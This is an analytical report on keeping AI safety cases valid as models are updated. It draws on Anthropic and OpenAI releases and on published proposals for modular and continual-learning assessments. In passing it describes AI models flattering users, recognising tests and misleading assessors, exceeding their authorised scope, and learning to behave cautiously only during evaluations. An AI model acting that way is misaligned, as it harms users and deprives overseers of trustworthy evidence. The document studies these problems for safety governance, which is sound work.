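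By September, Anthropic could no longer argue that Opus 5.5 was generally weaker. It had already decided that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, so it relied instead on its finding that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. This is a better way to reuse an old conclusion, because the developer identifies what the conclusion depended on and measures that in the new model. A later model that overcame those weaknesses would need a new argument, even if its average score had barely changed.

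For the thresholds that Mythos 5 had not reached, thezvi accepts the comparison with Opus 5, provided that lower cost and higher speed do not change the answer. Opus 5 sells for half the price of Fable 5, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about twice as many attempts with it. Thezvi also objects that models now get nearly full marks on the tests of autonomous work, which leaves Anthropic relying on impressions. Comparing scores would not show any large difference in ability between two models that both score close to 100%.

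Developers may also test a model less when they can compare it with a stronger one. Anthropic may skip expensive studies for models that do not advance the frontier, including uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It argues that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. In May, it skipped much of the manual testing for Opus 4.8 because Mythos was stronger. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thought this defensible but regretted the lost practice. He also warned of double counting, where a company holds back a model as too dangerous and then cites that model to show that a weaker one adds little risk. He did not think Anthropic had done this with Opus 4.8.

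The thresholds have also changed. Version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. To reach it, a model now has to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, rather than significantly help people who pose a threat. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger that concerns it, while thezvi considers it a weakening. A model that fell short of the old threshold also falls short of the new, harder one, but if a model had reached the old threshold, Anthropic would have to look at the evidence again.

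Anthropic also chose safeguards by matching them to models of similar ability, rather than always reusing those of the previous Opus model. Opus 5 received the protections against biological misuse that Anthropic had used for Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 received the expanded protections from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### When the earlier conclusion changes

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned Opus 5 as "very low" on 24 July. It reasoned partly that Fable 5's risk was very low, that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and that tests had found no new cause for concern. In August it raised its overall risk rating to "low". The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations (Anthropic).

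Nobody had retrained Fable 5 or Opus 5 in the meantime. New information about how Claude models behaved had weakened the earlier judgement, and with it the rating of Opus 5. Kelly and McDermid's procedure traces this kind of spread, and Anthropic can trace it too if each system card states which earlier conclusions it uses. The first rating, "very low", had lasted only a few weeks before it changed to "low".

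Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence about current ones. This is the first of its four arguments that the current models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden form of misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The other three concern experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, the specific training that the current models received, and tests of those models.

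The argument from experience is useful only if people would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models by now. If it were well hidden, several apparently trouble-free models in a row could all have it. Anthropic has other evidence in case this argument fails, much as the nuclear reactor's safety case had both a test and a code analysis. But the arguments share a weakness, because a model that recognises tests could mislead its assessors, whether it is the new model or one of its predecessors. Anthropic lists this evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

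For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the August report's overall rating and added new tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes these tests, which include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. They make the new evidence more relevant, but results on the wider set of tests are not directly comparable with an older model's results on the narrower set. To know whether the new model has improved on the old one, a developer has to run the new tests on both.

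Outside testers covered a small part of this. METR (2026) used five tasks to examine whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had ten business days of access, half the minimum that Samwald and colleagues suggest for most evaluations. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

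Anthropic's policy doesn't require outside review for each new model. The company must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request a review. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if it depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from competitors' models.

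### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because of this behaviour. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

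The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included new ways of using user feedback, changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent training data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

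A developer that tested every change separately could have missed this. But OpenAI did test the combined model, and it passed.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
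| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured users' approval and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' approval. The result was accurate, but a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial even if its advice was bad.

Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. They did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and two sets of favourable numbers. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

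The damage was limited because OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, then restored the earlier model over about 24 hours. It could not have recalled the model if it had published the parameters. The FDA asks device makers whether they can also restore an earlier version.

OpenAI promised afterwards to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release, and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had treated this update as fairly minor and had not announced it in advance.

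OpenAI had published the current version of its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update, but the framework would not have helped. It covers an incremental update only if the model becomes unexpectedly more capable, and sycophancy is not among the dangers it tracks. The update changed the model's manner but left its dangerous abilities much as they were, so OpenAI's ordinary release process was the only protection for this kind of change.

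OpenAI's later test of whether a model stays within its authorised target also followed an incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. As such tests accumulate, a known fault is less likely to return unnoticed in a later version. They protect much less against new faults, and here the experts' vague unease was more informative than the scores.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The development of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, had already shown how quickly an assessment can change. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI released the model in September with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

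OpenAI then planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release after internal safety tests. According to the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI appears not to have published the test results, so it is unclear how often the model failed or whether the failures came from new training, new tools or harder tests.

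If the account is right, it is a clear case against carrying over a good result from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. The tests GPT-6.1 failed may be different, but they also concern whether a model keeps to the limits it has been given. A developer that saw the perfect score and the small change in version number might have thought this test was the safest to skip.

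The case also shows a benefit of testing before release, because OpenAI could keep the older model in service while it investigated. This does not address the risk from models that only the company's own staff and software use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, covers some cases of internal use involving models that might get around human oversight.

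In September, OpenAI also proposed that developers should need a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. Because the model changes every day during training, a case written for one checkpoint would soon describe an earlier version, so the rule would have to specify how long each case lasts. A limit based on computing power would be easy to check but could miss a change in behaviour. A limit based on test results would track the danger more directly, but the developer would have to keep testing throughout the run to know when its case had expired.

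## Proposals for safety cases that survive a model update

Safety cases go out of date quickly, so a developer can either write one that covers some future changes as well as the present model, or build it so that engineers can replace the parts an update affects. Researchers have published proposals of both kinds since 2024, but few have applied them to real models.

### Allowing for changes in advance

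Buhl and colleagues take the first approach by including a margin in their sketch. The margin allows for further training that uses more than a tenth of the original run's computation, which for their model means more than 10^25 operations. The developer's evidence includes a forecast of how much later improvements will add to the model's abilities.

This margin suits the sketch's argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If that is true, an update that weakens the model's refusals does little harm. The margin would not help an argument that relies on refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken them with a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations.

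Google DeepMind makes a similar allowance for real models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the alert thresholds in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either. One unusually large gain in ability could prove this forecast wrong.

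The review mainly examines DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers are concerned that DeepMind is actively working to add many of these abilities. They want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and they want developers to justify how long a case remains valid. They also had no access to any hazard analysis behind the case. Without one, an outsider would struggle to work out which hazards need reassessing after an update.

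An expiry date is simpler to enforce than a margin. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp, whose main claim covers the system and, with some qualification, updates to it over three months. But an expiry date limits the age of the evidence, not how much the system can change. A three-month case for Claude Opus 5 would still have been valid for another month when Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

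An update can make a whole type of safety argument unusable. *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 page from what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks. More capable models might need different arguments, such as that safeguards would contain them. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. The institute planned to sketch such arguments in detail, but the page does not explain how to keep a finished safety case up to date.

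### A template for model updates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and offers a standard argument for developers to fill in after each update. It reviews 112 papers on safety cases and related methods. Many argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe or how much worse would be too much. At most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring of the system in use.

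The templates combine claims, arguments and evidence, and sort each into types. One distinction that is especially useful for updates is whether a claim that a system cannot do something rests on a control outside the model, such as a blocked network connection, or on the model's own behaviour, such as a refusal. Retraining leaves the network block in place but may remove the refusal. A developer who has labelled every claim this way already knows which ones retraining could invalidate.

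Lee and colleagues provide the continuous-evolution pattern for updates. Its main claim, which has four lines of support, is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U".

| Part of the argument | What the developer must show | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change control | It followed a formal procedure for making the update and, if necessary, reversing it | Records of the procedure and release approvals |
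| Comparison | Safety test scores show no statistically significant decline from the earlier version or another chosen system | Repeated tests and new evaluation reports |
| Monitoring | Safety measurements from the system in use stay within limits set in advance | Live indicators and incident trends |
| Governance | Somebody has rechecked and approved the revised safety case | An audit trail |

All evidence needs a date and an automatic link to earlier versions, which would do the work of Jaradat and Graydon's version labels.

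The comparison is the weakest part because it rejects an update only if the decline is statistically significant, and this rule failed in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. If the old version complied with 4 of 200 harmful requests and the new one with 9, the update would pass even though the rate had more than doubled. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues recommend non-inferiority tests for comparing an AI system with the human process it replaces. A developer could also use them to compare the old and new versions.

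The choice of comparator is also loosely constrained. Comparing each version with the one before it allows bio-creep, in which small losses in safety add up over successive updates. A developer allowed to choose a different system as the comparator can pick a weak one.

Monitoring cannot provide evidence about a new version on the day of its release, because the version has no record of use. The developer can first offer it to a small group of users, but OpenAI did this with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the results were favourable. Lee and colleagues take the idea of live indicators from *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal by Cârlan, Gomez and others to partly automate the revision of a safety case. They warn that such a system could overload its operators with evidence, and that developers still lack common standards and reliable tools for it.

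Lee and colleagues tried one of their other patterns on a real system, which uses GPT-4o to replace one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The gap is less than half a case, so it shows rough equality at best. The pattern requires a limit on the difference between the two kinds of pair, but Lee and colleagues applied their 5% limit to the human-AI pairs' inconsistency rate. The trial did not include a change of model. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the government would have to repeat the comparison with another model, though it could keep the 200 cases and the scoring method.

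### Starting the argument during development

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, proposes starting the safety case earlier and making it cover more. The approach is Balanced, Integrated and Grounded, meaning that it weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy, combines technical and social evidence, and builds on established safety practice. It applies to the whole system, not just the model.

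Under this approach, a model update is one of several events that can prompt a review of the safety case. If hospital staff stopped reading a model's summaries before signing them, the case would need revision even though the model had not changed. Considering more kinds of events makes missed effects less likely but gives engineers more to review after each release.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply York's tradition to the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far. They object that these sketches mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found nothing wrong with it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as bird strikes are only one part of its safety case.

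The proposal's own example covers two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers. For each hazard, the argument has separate branches for controls during development, at release and afterwards. In a related example of reducing risk, the developer accepts that the pre-training data contains dangerous knowledge, trains the model to refuse requests for it, and adds a second training method because the first is imperfect.

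If a safety case recorded these steps, a developer that altered the second training method could see which residual risk it had been meant to reduce, and would know to measure that risk again. A case based only on test scores would not show which risk to remeasure. But the record shows only what developers meant each training step to do, which may differ from its actual effect.

### An illustrative case with five modules

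The following example is invented. A company offers a chatbot based on its own language model and divides the safety case into five modules, each with one main claim:

- **Dangerous capability:** even without safeguards, the model gives little useful help to someone making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network.
- **Behaviour:** the model refuses harmful requests and keeps to its assigned task.
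- **Outer safeguards:** filters on inputs and outputs catch nearly all the harmful exchanges that the model would otherwise allow.
- **Security of the weights:** outsiders cannot steal the model's parameters, also called weights.
- **Monitoring after release:** staff notice misuse and can withdraw the model within a day.

The company considers three changes, one at a time. It could install a better input filter, briefly post-train the model to give clearer answers, or add a tool that lets the model run programs on internet-connected computers.

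| Module | New input filter | Further post-training | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | **Stands.** The tests ran without filters, on the same parameters | **Quick check.** Short tests show whether ability is still within the margin | **Redo.** The model can now carry out attacks as well as explain them |
| Behaviour | **Quick check.** Confirm that the filter passes on permitted requests unaltered | **Redo.** Any refusal may have changed | **Redo.** The old tests gave the model no chance to act |
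| Outer safeguards | **Redo.** The results describe the old filter | **Quick check.** The input filter is unchanged, but the output filter must read a new style of answer | **Redo.** Harmful instructions can arrive through web pages, and harm can occur without a written answer |
| Security of the weights | **Stands.** The filter runs on separate machines without access to the parameters | **Quick check.** Confirm that the same controls protect the new file and any saved checkpoints | **Redo** the network tests. Evidence on staff access and locked buildings stands |
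| Monitoring after release | **Quick check.** Fewer requests reach the model, so alarm levels may need adjusting | **Quick check.** Replay known misuse to see whether the alarms still work | **Redo.** Staff must now monitor actions as well as conversations |

The tool requires more new evidence than the post-training does, even though it changes no parameters. This agrees with the experiments in which one unchanged model did far more harm in one coding harness than in another. A developer that based its retesting on whether it had retrained the model would get this case badly wrong.

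The quick check for dangerous capabilities after post-training is the most debatable entry. It is reasonable only if the company left a margin in the original safety case, as Buhl and colleagues do, and the short tests are sensitive to the abilities that matter. If the scores rise beyond the margin, or the model already scores close to 100%, the company has to repeat the longer studies with experts.

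A quick check can also fail to show whether monitoring still works after an update. Some monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that monitoring this way became harder between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. After a change like that, the company would have to test the monitoring again in full, not just replay a few known attacks.

After an update, each module's evidence may still be accurate but no longer support the overall safety case. Suppose the filters miss one dangerous request in a hundred, and the company accepted this rate because the model's answers would be little help to an attacker. If post-training makes the answers much more useful, the filters still miss one dangerous request in a hundred, but that rate may now be too high. The contract between the capability and safeguards modules therefore has to state how capable the model can become before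 the safeguards are no longer adequate.

### Whether the boundaries are real

The case for dividing the argument is strongest for safeguards outside the model. A locked building protects new parameters as well as old ones, and a drill in withdrawing a model tests much the same staff and software whichever version is in service. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies the same division to testing. After an update, a developer can often reuse its task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. According to the paper, releasing models too quickly to gather this evidence may make a proposed use impractical, but it does not make evidence about an earlier model "applicable by default".

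*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) takes a similar view of research papers that test AI models. It argues that a complete rerun after every release is often unnecessary, and that the effort should depend on the stakes and on how sensitive each claim is to the model. Claims about current ability are among the most sensitive, and the paper's reasons for revisiting them include changes to the harness as well as major new models.

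Strict limits on what a model can do can make replacing it almost irrelevant to a safety claim. Sun and colleagues let an AI analyst choose only among permitted analyses, and validate a rule that limits the error rate whichever analysis it chooses. The developer can then replace the model, edit its prompt or accept a supplier's update without running new simulations, provided the permitted analyses and their decision rules stay the same. A new kind of input does require new simulations. The limit holds however the model behaves, much like a partition around a program in an aircraft computer. A chatbot that writes free text has no such list of permitted answers, though a company could restrict a tool to a short list of actions.

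One objection to modular cases is that the modules may not be independent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) observes that a model's safety training and its abilities share the same parameters, with no "firewall" between them. The capability and behaviour modules in the example are therefore two sets of claims about one component. Separating them helps the company organise its tests but gives no assurance that training aimed at one will leave the other unchanged.

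Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting a case into pieces such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. Lee and colleagues present their patterns as modules that developers can update independently, but they also say that nobody can assess a model's safety properties separately from its prompts, tools and setting. These two claims are compatible only if a change to one module triggers at least a check of the others, as in most of the table.

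A model update can also weaken some of the outer safeguards around the model. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts a member of staff. If the company builds that assistant from the same model as the chatbot, one round of post-training changes both. The chatbot could become more likely to answer a dangerous question and the assistant less likely to report it, much as one software error disabled both of Ariane 5's guidance units. Using a different model for the assistant would reduce this risk, as would keeping the assistant on an older version until engineers have tested the new one in that role.

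### Models that learn while in use

All these proposals assume that a developer can identify a specific version of a model and test it. This is generally possible with today's large models because their parameters stay fixed between releases. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, it retrieves the name from stored text, which the company can delete. With continual learning, however, a model's parameters change as people use it.

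The Oxford article describes a hypothetical programming assistant that adjusts its parameters whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It passes its safety tests, and customers then use it for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users insist, mostly truthfully, that they have good reasons for requests it has refused, and it gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them. The original test results no longer describe the system, even though nobody has attacked it or released an update.

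For such a model, the company with five modules would have to apply the post-training column of the table every day. Its evidence about locked buildings would remain valid, but it could not say when the next behaviour test was due, because there would be no release to set the date.

A developer could test the model continuously, but the article warns that the model could learn from the tests. To avoid that, the developer could save a copy, switch off its learning and test the copy. The developer would then have a series of fixed versions again, and would need to know how much the live model could change between copies. If each customer's model learned separately, the developer would have thousands of models to copy. Medical devices that adapt to individual hospitals have the same problem.

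The article suggests drift bounds, which would trigger a new assessment when a model differs too much from the tested version. There is no agreed way to measure that difference. A measure based on parameters could miss a small change that stops the model from refusing a request, and one based on test scores would miss whatever the tests do not cover. Detailed logs of what the model learned would help investigators after an incident but would not prevent one.

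Another suggestion is to check the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers had identified fifty internal features that produce refusals, they could check that all fifty were intact after every batch of learning, and might catch a problem before the model's behaviour visibly changed. They would have to choose the right features, because those that recognise harmful requests may survive training that stops the refusals. Methods for following features through training are still immature.

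The most ambitious proposal is to divide the model into a stable part that holds its safety behaviour and a changeable part that learns. This would supply the internal boundary that critics say is missing, and developers could also use it for ordinary retraining. They would still have to show, as engineers must for a partition, that the changeable part could not override the stable one. According to the article, none of these measures was fully developed as of January 2026, but continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models either, which leaves some time to develop the measures.
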